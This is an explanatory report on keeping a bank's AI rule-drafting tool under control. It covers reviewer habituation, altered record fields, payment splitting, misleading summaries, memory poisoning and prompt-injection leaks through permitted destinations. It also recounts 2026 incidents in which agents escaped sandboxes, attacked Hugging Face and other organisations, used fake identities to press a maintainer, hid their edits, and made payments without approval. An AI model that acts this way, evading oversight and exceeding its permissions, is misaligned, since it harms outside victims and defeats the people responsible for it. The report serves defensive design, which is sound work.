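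The study used one fairly small open model, so stronger models might propose better edits. But its main recommendation makes sense for any rule. Each proposal should specify the result it is meant to improve, and the system should accept the change only if a rerun shows that improvement. The system should then retire the change when the effect fades.

Measuring the effect of a change to an agent takes many reruns because the agent's results vary between runs. The researchers estimate that detecting a drop of 0.2 comments per pull request would take about 225 paired reruns. At the bank, a single rerun of last month's transfers gives the exact difference between the two limits on those cases. The bank can repeat the comparison every few months and remove rules that no longer catch anything, though it still has to allow for chance variation in the number of frauds.

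### How carefully do people review AI-written changes?

Most of the evidence on human review comes from software, where researchers can study millions of pull requests. Business rules may receive closer attention than ordinary code, but organisations often keep both in the same kind of repository and approve them the same way.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company aimed to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times.

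| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Human reviewers continued to approve about half of all pull requests without comment. Yet the share of pull requests that reversed earlier work fell slightly, and He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The thinner review may have been good enough for these changes. But reversals reflect only faults that somebody noticed and fixed by undoing the change, and a fraud rule that wrongly releases one transfer in a thousand could go unnoticed for months.

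Open-source projects show a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in repositories for AI research and development, people reviewed about 80% of changes without traces of AI. The rate for changes with traces was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 64% fewer comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes than on changes in early 2024. For other changes the fall was 54%, so most of the decline was not specific to AI-assisted changes. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in its dataset received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that took place.

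Configuration files are closer to production rules than most code, because a small edit can change how a live system behaves. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) examined 26,999 merged pull requests from the summer of 2025 in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*. Agents rarely changed both a program and its deployment configuration at once. When they did, 43% to 56% of the changes, depending on the dataset, were merged without outside review, in a median time of under 31 minutes. Among contributors without write access to the project, the odds of human review were 63.7% lower for agents than for people. For example, if people reviewed 73% of human changes, they would review about 50% of agents' changes.

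Soualhi and Suleiman also warn that these changes can alter the tests meant to check them. The bank should therefore keep its acceptance tests where the AI tool can't edit them.

Reviewers may also relax with experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents. From the earliest tenth of each person's reviews to the latest tenth, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and comments on specific lines fell by 22%, though the size of the pull requests hardly changed. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell between January and June 2025, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

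Yu and colleagues think habit and workload explain this better than justified trust. The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because reviewers also have less to comment on when the code is good. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly, and the agents may have improved. Their suggestions are still easy to adopt. They recommend rotating reviewers and having a second person look at some of the changes whenever one reviewer has approved a long series.

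Other findings suggest that reviewers take more care over AI-written code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) asked the same 239 practitioners about both kinds of change. If doubts remained, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. These answers describe what people say they would do, and the repository records suggest that many changes never reach such a careful reviewer. Even among careful code reviewers, 61% often approved some agent actions without close review, according to a survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026).

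Maintainers can be more suspicious of AI-written changes even when those changes are no worse than human ones. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) analysed 349,156 pull requests that changed files defining servers, networks and access permissions. For the same type of change in the same project, the acceptance rate was 8.4 percentage points lower for openly AI-written changes than for human ones. But in 2,645 matched pairs, 10.4% of AI changes and 10.3% of human changes introduced wasteful or poorly organised configuration. This comparison didn't cover security or correctness, so maintainers may have had other good reasons to accept fewer AI changes. Using a smaller dataset, *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) found that agents' changes to build and deployment settings passed automated builds about as often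 as their other changes.

An experiment can test whether reviewers catch wrong changes more directly than repository records can. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 385 participants each had to accept or reject a proposed revision. They accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. Labelling a revision as written by AI or by a person had no statistically supported effect. This suggests that splitting a complicated rule change into simple ones would help the bank's reviewers more than a warning label.

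### More proposals with the same access

The repository studies don't reveal what share of harmful changes reviewers catch, so the bank has to reason with assumptions. Let N be the number of proposals a year, h the share that are harmful and c the share of harmful ones that the checks catch. The expected number of harmful rules installed each year is

N × h × (1 − c)

Suppose the bank's tool makes 200 proposals a year, 2% of them are harmful, and the checks catch 70% of the harmful ones. Then 4 proposals a year are harmful, and on average the checks stop 2.8 of them and 1.2 reach production. If the tool makes 2,000 proposals a year and nothing else changes, an average of 12 harmful rules a year reach production.

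The tool has no write access in either case, and every installed rule has a valid approval, but the bank installs ten times as many bad rules in one case as in the other.

A tenfold increase is plausible. AllPath's nightly reviews produced 56 revisions in five weeks for one person's accounts, a rate of nearly 600 a year. If each review takes two hours, the work would grow from 400 hours a year to 4,000, more than two full-time jobs. The catch rate would probably fall below 70%. If the bank hired no one and the rate fell to 35%, it would install 26 harmful rules a year.

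To get back to 1.2 missed harmful proposals at the higher volume, the checks would have to catch 97% of them. Better automatic tests could also achieve this by reducing the harmful share from 2% to 0.2% before a person reviews the proposals. The easiest solution is to limit the number of proposals. The tool can test any number of ideas in the sandbox and submit only the 200 most promising, and code outside the sandbox can enforce that limit.

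The bank can't easily learn its real catch rate from experience. With 200 proposals and independent errors, there is a 30% chance that no harmful rule gets through in a given year, and staff might conclude that the checks are perfect. A better method is to plant known bad drafts among the real ones. If reviewers catch 35 of 50, the true rate is probably between about 57% and 83%. The installer also needs the hashes of the planted drafts so it can refuse any that a reviewer approves.

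## What can a confined tool still affect?

Suppose the sandbox works and the rule store changes only through approved changes. A decision also depends on the facts of the case. If E is the rule engine, R the rules and x the facts, then

decision = E(R, x)

The promise that AI tools cannot alter the production rules, R, does not cover the facts they are applied to, the choice of which requests to send to the engine, or what staff do after reading a report. A tool that only studies copied files and drafts rules can still mislead people and may be able to leak data. If the bank also lets an agent correct customer records or make payments, the agent can change the outcome of individual cases without changing any rule.

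### Changing the facts that a rule reads

A bank's rule should hold a transfer of 12,000 to an account that is 5 days old. But the bank lets an agent correct mistakes in customer records, and the agent changes the account's opening date.

| | Correct record | Altered record |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Account age | 5 days | 400 days |
| Amount above 10,000? | yes | yes |
| Account under 30 days old? | yes | no |
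| Decision | hold | release |

The rule is unchanged and still passes all its tests. If staff rerun the case in June from the stored record, they get "release" again.

A typo can lead an agent to change the wrong record without exceeding its permissions. In an example from AAIF, the Agentic AI Foundation, a customer asks an agent to update the address on account 123, but a typo in a support ticket leads the agent to update account 132 instead. The customer database reports success. The agent had permission to edit both accounts, and the database had no record of which one the customer meant.

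Access control has the same weakness, since it uses stored facts about people and files to decide who may open what. Hu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn (2019), in *Attribute Considerations for Access Control Systems*, note that a wrong value leads to a wrong decision whether the cause is carelessness, delay or malice. They recommend that whoever requests access be unable to change the facts used to decide the request. At the bank, an agent that handles a held transfer should therefore not have permission to edit the opening date of the recipient's account.

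To control this, the bank limits write access to input data. It lists every field that a production rule reads and requires separate approval to correct any of them. AAIF suggests a permission that covers one field on one account and expires after a single use, which would have stopped the edit to account 132. It would not stop an agent from entering the wrong date in the permitted field. The list also goes out of date when the rules change. If the bank adds a condition about the customer's country, the country field needs protection from that day on.

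Field limits also miss a series of reasonable edits that together change a decision. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, give an example from commercial insurance, where an application with three or more material exceptions must go to a more senior person:

| Step | Exceptions left |
|---|---|
| Read the application | 4 |
| Correct an address, so that two locations become one | 3 |
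| Match a past loss to one already on file | 2 |
| Treat a small difference in floor area as immaterial | 1 |

The program that routes applications finds one exception and doesn't escalate. Each step was within its permissions, and no single step would have prevented escalation, because removing one of four exceptions still leaves three. Kurady and colleagues would have the router recount the exceptions from the original application. That works only if the earlier steps saved what they removed. Somebody must also judge what counts as material, and if a language model does the recount, it may well make the same judgment as the model it is checking. The example is constructed, and they don't report how often such cases occur.

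Edits can also destroy information that a person needs later. *Bank-World* (2026) tested four models on banking tasks, including one on equipment financing where the file already contained a review note. In 31 of 32 attempts, the model replaced the note and lost its statement that the supporting documents were attached for the person making the decision. A notes field that only allows additions would have prevented this, though a model could still add something misleading.

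### Staying under a limit by splitting an action

Suppose the bank has an agent that makes payments, and a customer wants to send 24,000 to a new account. The engine would hold a single transfer of 24,000, but if the agent sends three transfers of 8,000 instead, each is below the limit and the engine releases all of them.

An agent might split a payment simply because smaller payments go through and the large one didn't. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warns that an agent pursuing its assigned goal can create weaknesses that are hard to spot in real time. Agents may also cooperate when someone else wants to split a payment. In one test case in *FinVault* (2026), a safety benchmark for financial agents, the agent agreed every time to split a transaction to avoid a reporting rule.

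A cumulative limit answers this. Let S be the total that the customer has sent to the account in the past 24 hours, including the present transfer:

hold if S > 10,000 and account age in days < 30

For the three transfers, S is 8,000, then 16,000, then 24,000. The engine releases the first transfer and holds the other two, so up to 8,000 can still reach a thief. The system must update the total before it checks the next transfer. Otherwise, three requests that arrive together could all be checked against the same outdated total and pass.

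US banks already apply a cumulative limit to cash. According to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, guidance from the US bank regulators' joint council, a bank must report any cash transaction above $10,000. Several transactions on one business day count as one if the bank knows that they are for the same person. (The Treasury is considering higher reporting thresholds, as PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reported in September, so the figure may change.)

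The cash rules also show what a cumulative limit misses. Banks don't automatically add up the transactions of separately incorporated firms that have the same owner. They also don't add together deposits of $9,900 made on different days. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, explains that these deposits are still illegal "structuring" if the customer makes them to avoid a report, but a total can't establish that purpose. FFIEC's *Appendix G* cautions that a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and again on Wednesday may have done nothing wrong, and tells banks to look at the account's history.

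A longer period catches more splitting but delays more honest customers. With a seven-day total, the bank would notice payments of 8,000 a day for three days. But if a customer paid a newly established builder 3,000 on each of four days, it would also hold the fourth payment.

Besides splitting, an agent can get past a correct limit by acting after the check, when the amount has changed. In another example from Kurady and colleagues, an insurer must refer any account with more than $250,000 in recent losses to a manager. The account passes the check with $210,000 in losses. A later document adds $75,000, but the check is not run again, and the insurer issues a quote automatically.

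*Bank-World* measured something similar in tasks where an agent had to get approval for a payment of a specific amount. Google's Gemini made 12 financial transactions without prior approval and five above the approved amount. In one attempt it transferred $51,800 when only $43,650 was approved. Anthropic's Opus acted without approval 11 times and OpenAI's Sol eight times. Sol also made five payments that were $20.47 too low. The program that sends the money could have refused all of these by comparing each request with the recorded approval at the moment of payment, as the commit adapter in *Guarded Commits* does for rule changes.

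### Influencing people through reports

Staff who review held transfers can release them, which the agent cannot do. If the agent wrongly reports that the recipient's identity has been confirmed, a reviewer may release the money. Neither the agent nor the reviewer has exceeded their permissions, and the log records the release as a human decision.

A wrong recommendation can mislead even very experienced people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Inexperienced readers rated 19.8% of cases correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 79.7% otherwise. For very experienced readers, the figures were 45.5% and 82.3%.

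Other experiments found much smaller effects. Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gave up a correct judgment for wrong AI advice in about 7% of cases, and AI support generally improved their performance. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them more severe. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. The two groups followed wrong advice at rates of 9.0% and 3.9%, and both rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

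Effort probably explains some of the difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work and when they viewed AI more favourably.

In last month's test, 3,800 of the 4,000 held transfers were legitimate, so a tool that always recommended release would be right 95% of the time. One of the bank's reviewers could agree with it for days before seeing a fraud. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* quotes Patrick Hall of George Washington University on such work: "People just aren't great at boring vigilance tasks."

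Even an accurate report can mislead by what it leaves out. Kurady and colleagues follow an insurance application through a chain of summaries. The original contains five facts that matter, including a coverage gap, pending litigation and a large past loss "under investigation". One summary drops the gap and the litigation because neither affects the rating formula. It keeps the loss but omits that the investigation is still open. Each summary is faithful to the one before it, but only one of the five facts reaches the underwriter, who approves an application they would have referred if they had seen the full file. Reading more carefully wouldn't have helped the underwriter, because the summary didn't contain the missing facts.

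The usual control is an independent report, which ordinary code builds from the original records without using the tool's text. For a held transfer, it might list the amount, the account's age, earlier complaints and whether anybody contacted the recipient. The order of reading also matters, because people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before seeing it, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). Explanations can make over-reliance worse, unless checking them is much easier than doing the task alone.

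An independent report has three weaknesses. It uses the same database, so an altered opening date will appear in both reports. It contains only the facts that somebody thought to include, so it may have no field for a note about pending litigation. And it doesn't help with cases that the tool never brings to anyone's attention. The bank can find those only by having staff examine a random sample of unflagged transfers. Kurady and colleagues also acknowledge that full independence, which requires reaching each decision again from the original file, costs nearly as much as doing the work without automation.

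### Sending data through a permitted destination

An agent can leak data even when the sandbox's proxy lets it contact only permitted destinations, as Anthropic found with Claude Cowork. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own service to function, so that address was on the list of permitted destinations. A file in a user's folder contained hidden instructions, and Claude followed them and uploaded other files from the folder to an outsider's account on the same service. The virtual machine worked as designed, and the proxy forwarded the data because the destination was on the list.

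Anthropic had thought of the list as a filter on destinations. It now regards each entry as a grant of everything the destination can do. If D is the set of permitted destinations and F(d) is the set of functions that destination d offers, the tool can use

⋃ F(d), taken over every d in D

Suppose the bank lets its tool access a fraud database's website to look up suspicious accounts. If the site also lets subscribers upload and share files, the tool can do that too, although nobody at the bank considered uploads when approving the address. The tool will also be able to use any functions the site's owner adds later.

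Anthropic fixed the leak with a second proxy that checks requests to Anthropic's service and passes only those that carry the session's own token. A request that uses somebody else's account fails, even though it goes to the same destination.

For the bank, this would confine uploads to the bank's own account at the fraud database. It wouldn't help if that account has a folder shared with other subscribers. The database's owner also receives whatever the tool puts in a look-up, such as a customer's name. An agent that took full control of the virtual machine could presumably also tamper with Anthropic's proxy, which runs there because only software inside the machine can distinguish the session's own requests from those of other customers.

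The model may not refuse to send confidential data out. In February 2026, Anthropic ran an internal exercise in which a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine work but included a step that sent confidential data outside the company. Claude carried out that step in 24 of 25 runs.

That result is startling because Anthropic also reports that only about 0.1% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on a prompt injection benchmark. The exercise used one prompt, so its rate doesn't carry over to other requests, but the gap makes sense. The model's defences are designed to detect instructions that the user didn't give, and here the user had given them. Anthropic observes that a human contractor would have done the same, and concludes that only the environment could have stopped the leak, by blocking the transmission or keeping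 the confidential file out of the agent's reach.

Keeping the file out of the sandbox is the more reliable of the two protections. The bank's tool can't disclose names that staff masked before copying the data. But the tool needs the limit of 10,000, so staff can't mask that. A leak may not be visible in the logs, because an upload to a permitted site looks like any other successful request.

### Carrying text into later sessions

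Many agents save notes for later sessions. Starting each session in a new sandbox removes leftover files and programs, but if the notes are stored elsewhere and loaded again, the new session starts with whatever the old one saved. For example, the bank's agent might read in a letter that a group of accounts has already been verified, and save the claim as a fact. A month later, in a new session, it could repeat the claim in a report without mentioning the letter.

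*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. In both, malicious instructions saved in one session influenced later sessions with no further action by the attacker. Hermes was much more vulnerable, partly because it loads its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. The agents' freedom to save and retrieve notes helps them with long tasks, but it also made them easier to corrupt.

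*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents without defences. Their accuracy was 91% to 97% when nobody had tampered with the memory, but planted text corrupted the result in 55% to 67% of attack cases. A bank that tested only ordinary use would therefore see an agent that works well. Text from other agents or tools did more damage than text from the user.

That finding matters when agents work together. If one agent summarises customers' letters and another drafts rules from the summaries, the first can protect the second by passing on only a few structured facts, such as dates and amounts. But Anthropic warns that an agent may instead trust a summary more than the original because it came from another agent. People can also spread harmful text. After the February exercise, Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt in the company's chat, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read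 that chat. The company added a marker to the prompt so that it could detect whether an agent had picked it up.

Warning the model about untrusted text helps only partly. AAIF cites tests in which a warning reduced one kind of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%. A stronger control is to record where each saved item came from and use ordinary code to limit how it can be used. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes a system that binds an item to its origin when the agent saves it. A value from an untrusted source then can't determine a consequential action, such as where to send data, unless a separate step has raised the value's authority.

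This control reduced the attack success rate from 51% to 61% down to 0%, even after eight intervening sessions. The researchers also rebuilt four attacks published by others, and the control blocked all 1,152 attempts. The agents completed 264 of 384 ordinary tasks both with and without the control. When a language model judged the content of saved items instead, one of the four attacks still leaked data in 43.8% of attempts. Checking the origin of saved items seems better, because a false statement can look ordinary.

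The figures cover only harmful actions, and a false note can still end up in a report that a person reads. Content from a trusted origin can also be bad, as the employee who pasted the prompt in February showed. If a summary inherits the lowest trust level of anything it draws on, as under Biba's low-water mark policy, one customer letter makes a whole report untrusted. Staff would then have to raise the authority of so many items that they might stop looking at them closely.

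### Slowing down shared systems

A tool can affect production without sending it any data if the two share processors, disks or a database. Deloitte gives the hypothetical example of an investment-optimising agent that slows down other critical systems by looping through thousands of scenarios every few seconds.

The slowdown can be sudden. In the simplest model of a queue, with one server and requests that arrive at random,

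average response time = processing time / (1 − u)

where u is the share of time that the server is busy. If the engine needs 10 ms for each transfer, customers wait 20 ms on average when the server is half busy and 100 ms when it is 90% busy. At 99% they wait a full second. A tool that tests rules on the same server could use a modest extra share of its capacity and cause most of that delay.

The bank can set quotas on the tool's processor time, memory and database queries, or give it separate machines. A quota for each sandbox doesn't limit total use if somebody starts a hundred sandboxes. Separate machines don't protect services that the tool and the production system share, such as the network or log storage.

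A setting that few people would think of as part of the rules determines what happens to a transfer when the engine is slow. Some payment systems may release a transfer if the engine hasn't answered within, say, two seconds, so that customers don't have to wait. If the engine is overloaded, such a system would let through a transfer of 12,000 to a 5-day-old account, even though the rule and the customer's record are both correct. If the system holds unanswered transfers instead, the thief gets nothing, but every honest customer has to wait too.

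## How have sandboxes failed in practice?

In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, attacked organisations unrelated to their tasks. Most of the agents were taking security tests and none was drafting business rules, but their sandboxes relied on the same kinds of components that a bank's would. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all published accounts of what went wrong.

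### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI uses cloud sandboxes to run code that its models write during training and testing. For many tasks, it turned off internet access and intended each agent to work alone. The agents still needed software packages, so their sandboxes could contact Artifactory, a third-party package server that OpenAI ran on its own network. The server could reach the internet to download packages.

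The sandbox's permitted connection to a package server was the weak point, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents left messages for one another on the server and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. In July they broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first message on the package server |
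| May 26 | An agent reaches the internet |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator access to the package server |
| July 4 and 5 | The agents' traffic crashes the server, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| July 8 | OpenAI has rebuilt the server, but agents regain internet access |
| July 10 to 12 | Agents find exposed credentials and break into Hugging Face |
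| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the package server during the incident, and some agents looked for answers elsewhere. Most already had the right text, but some had read that the public version of the test also checks how a model obtained it, and many kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the text. OpenAI's own version had no such check, so the extra work could not have improved their scores.

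The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

According to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face's controls refused 84 operations on its stores of credentials and keys, but the agents still got into one item that held 136 keys. They also obtained write permissions. Hugging Face found no unauthorised code or package in what it shipped, and no database write on the machines it examined. A similar finding about a bank's rule store would give the bank little reassurance, because the guarantee that agents cannot alter the rules fails as soon as an agent is able to write to the store, even if it never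 does.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. The people who led the July 5 response did not know what the other team had noticed in May, so they fixed a crashed server without realising that agents were cooperating through it. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, by the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), criticises OpenAI for rebuilding the server without patching a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. The alert that finally worked came 54 days after an agent first reached the internet and eight days after agents first ran code at Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that even then, OpenAI did not connect its test to the break-in until it contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials.

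OpenAI already had software that reads models' written reasoning and flags dangerous plans, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI later ran the software on the records and found that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

In a separate test, a second internal model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). PocketOS lost its database in a similar way, through a forgotten token that a person had left behind.

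### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

All four happened during exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text. The environments were supposed to have no internet access, and the models were told in their prompts that they had none. But Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the environments, had misunderstood each other and left the connection open, so the models did not have to break through any barrier to reach the internet.

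| Model | Harm | Did it stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | broke into third parties' systems | attacked after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | took credentials and user data from a real company with the fictional target's name, and deleted records | no, though its reasoning identified the company as real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran, then entered a security firm's database | no, and its reasoning described the systems as simulated |
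| Internal research model | scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application | yes, after its reasoning identified the target as real |

Anthropic began its search on July 23 and found three of the incidents by the next day, about three months after the earliest. It didn't find the January incident involving Opus 4.6 until August, because the first search had missed some transcripts. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed anything. A wider scan then covered 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million in detail, and found nothing else as serious.

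In July, Anthropic mostly blamed the open connection, because the models kept treating real systems as part of the exercise in their written reasoning. It withdrew that explanation in September, after restarting Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with edits that made it clearer that the internet was real. The model behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that had stopped by itself continued the attack in most reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

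A fourth public statement, in October, covered milder cases, but some came from Anthropic's internal use of Claude rather than tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, ran commands on a server with a basic flaw, and got around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal. But a model that works around a paywall while doing an office task is closer to the bank's situation than one told to break into something.

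### AISI's test with the internet switched on

AISI had a different problem, because its sandbox worked. The virtual machines were meant to keep agents away from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out. But AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the model providers' filters against cyberattacks.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one security challenge. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations between July 25 and 28. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

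In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that several attempts failed only because people were vigilant.

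This is the closest of the 2026 cases to an attack on the bank's approval step. The agent had no write access to the project, so it targeted the person who did. A bank can make such an attack much harder by tying each proposal and comment to an account that only staff can create, so an agent can't invent colleagues who support its draft. An append-only record would also preserve whatever the agent later tried to change.

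Nobody was watching the test as it ran. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on the morning of July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

The runs were also not fully separate. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub, and later agents found and used them. Starting each run in a new virtual machine does not remove what earlier runs left on external websites.

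### Which components failed

Anthropic concludes from its products that the weakest layer is usually the one a company built itself. gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors have been dependable, but the proxy Anthropic wrote itself failed and let Cowork's files leak.

Claude Code had a similar weakness. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws that let a malicious project run code at start-up, before the user agreed to trust the project. Anthropic had written the start-up sequence too, and fixed the flaws by making it wait for the user's agreement before processing the project's settings.

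The explanation is plausible. Many organisations use gVisor and the common hypervisors, and attackers have looked for flaws in them for years. Far fewer people have examined a proxy that one company wrote for one product. At the bank, the corresponding parts would be the script that copies transfer records into the sandbox and the program that takes drafts out. These deserve more of the security team's time than the choice between two hypervisors.

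The lesson doesn't fit every case, though. OpenAI's package server was a commercial product, Irregular's environments failed because of a setting, and AISI's allowed the connection on purpose. In each of these cases, the agents got out, or did harm, through a connection to something outside the sandbox. In the notation used earlier for a remote rule store, Rₛ (the sandbox has a network route) was true, although in Irregular's case everyone responsible thought it was false.

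According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic's monitors found no case in its recent internal tests of a model breaking through the company's own sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. They did find several configuration mistakes that models had used, none of which led to a break-in elsewhere. This supports the view that, at least at Anthropic, sandboxes fail more often because of their settings than because of the isolation technology.

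The technology can fail. OpenAI's agents chained together previously unknown flaws, even though the company's sandbox had passed tests beforehand. Anthropic's record doesn't show otherwise, because it comes mostly from models that had easier ways to escape.

### How a rule-drafting tool differs

The bank's tool is much less likely to behave like this, because the agents in the security tests were told to attack something and their operators had switched off safeguards that customers normally get. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that its usual ChatGPT instructions and surrounding software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym.

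The test runs in Anthropic's incidents were also long. Each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and companies repeat such tests thousands of times. A tool that spends an hour on last month's transfers has far fewer chances to find a gap in its sandbox.

Faulty training may also have contributed. OpenAI found that one training run had rewarded agents for probing their surroundings. Anthropic tested this idea by training a model on 80 environments in which it could cheat. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while the company's public models did not misbehave as much. A bank can't inspect its supplier's training, so it can't know how much of this tendency its own model has.

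So we can infer little about the bank from how often these incidents happen, but it could easily have the same gaps. For example, the bank's tool and its build server might install Python packages from the same internal server. If the tool can alter a package there, it has another indirect path to the rule store, like the shared folder of saved files. Few people drawing the access graph would include this path, because downloading a package looks like read-only access.

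Irregular's mistake is easy to guard against. Before each session, a script in the sandbox can try to connect to an outside website and to the rule store, and cancel the session if either attempt succeeds. The script tests only the routes someone thought of, so it would have caught Irregular's open connection but not the flaws in OpenAI's package server.

Impossible tasks are another avoidable risk. ExploitGym had many tasks that no model had solved, and AISI found that misconfigured prompts had made the tasks in some of its runs look impossible to complete without going out of bounds. A bank might ask its tool for a limit that catches every theft without delaying any honest customer. No such limit exists, so the instructions should allow the tool to report that and stop.

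Finally, somebody has to act on warnings. There may be a harmless reason why an agent repeatedly tries to reach the rule database, but the bank should decide in advance who investigates and who can stop the tool. At OpenAI, one team's observation in May did not reach the people who needed it in July.

### What the organisations changed

All three organisations now allow internet access only when there is a reason for it. AISI already used finer network controls in its other evaluations and is now adding them to its cyber tests. Anthropic went further in October and cut live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

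OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI is also redesigning its network so that an attacker who takes over one service cannot reach the internet through that service alone. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must also be independent of one another.

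A bank could directly copy the company's new rule for severe alerts. If the people on duty can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule causes some unnecessary pauses, but no one has to prove that an attack is under way before pausing the activity.

These measures did not end the problem at once. According to Green, OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model in September after an agent used DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, to contact an outside chatbot. A proxy that filters web traffic might not catch such contact.

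Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It has added a classifier, a program that recognises attempts to escape or unexpected internet access, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person. It also wrote rules for outside firms that test its unreleased models without the usual safeguards:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and the firm checks this before every evaluation.
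- The model's API keys stay outside the sandbox.
- The model first tries to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.
- The firm confirms that each task has a solution.
- The prompt gives limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as descriptions ("You do not have internet access").
- A monitor that knows the limits watches the run and ends it if the model crosses them.

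The rule about wording comes from the July incidents. A false description gave the models a reason to treat real systems as simulated, while an instruction would have applied even with the connection open. But an agent can still ignore instructions, as Replit's agent did with eleven of them.

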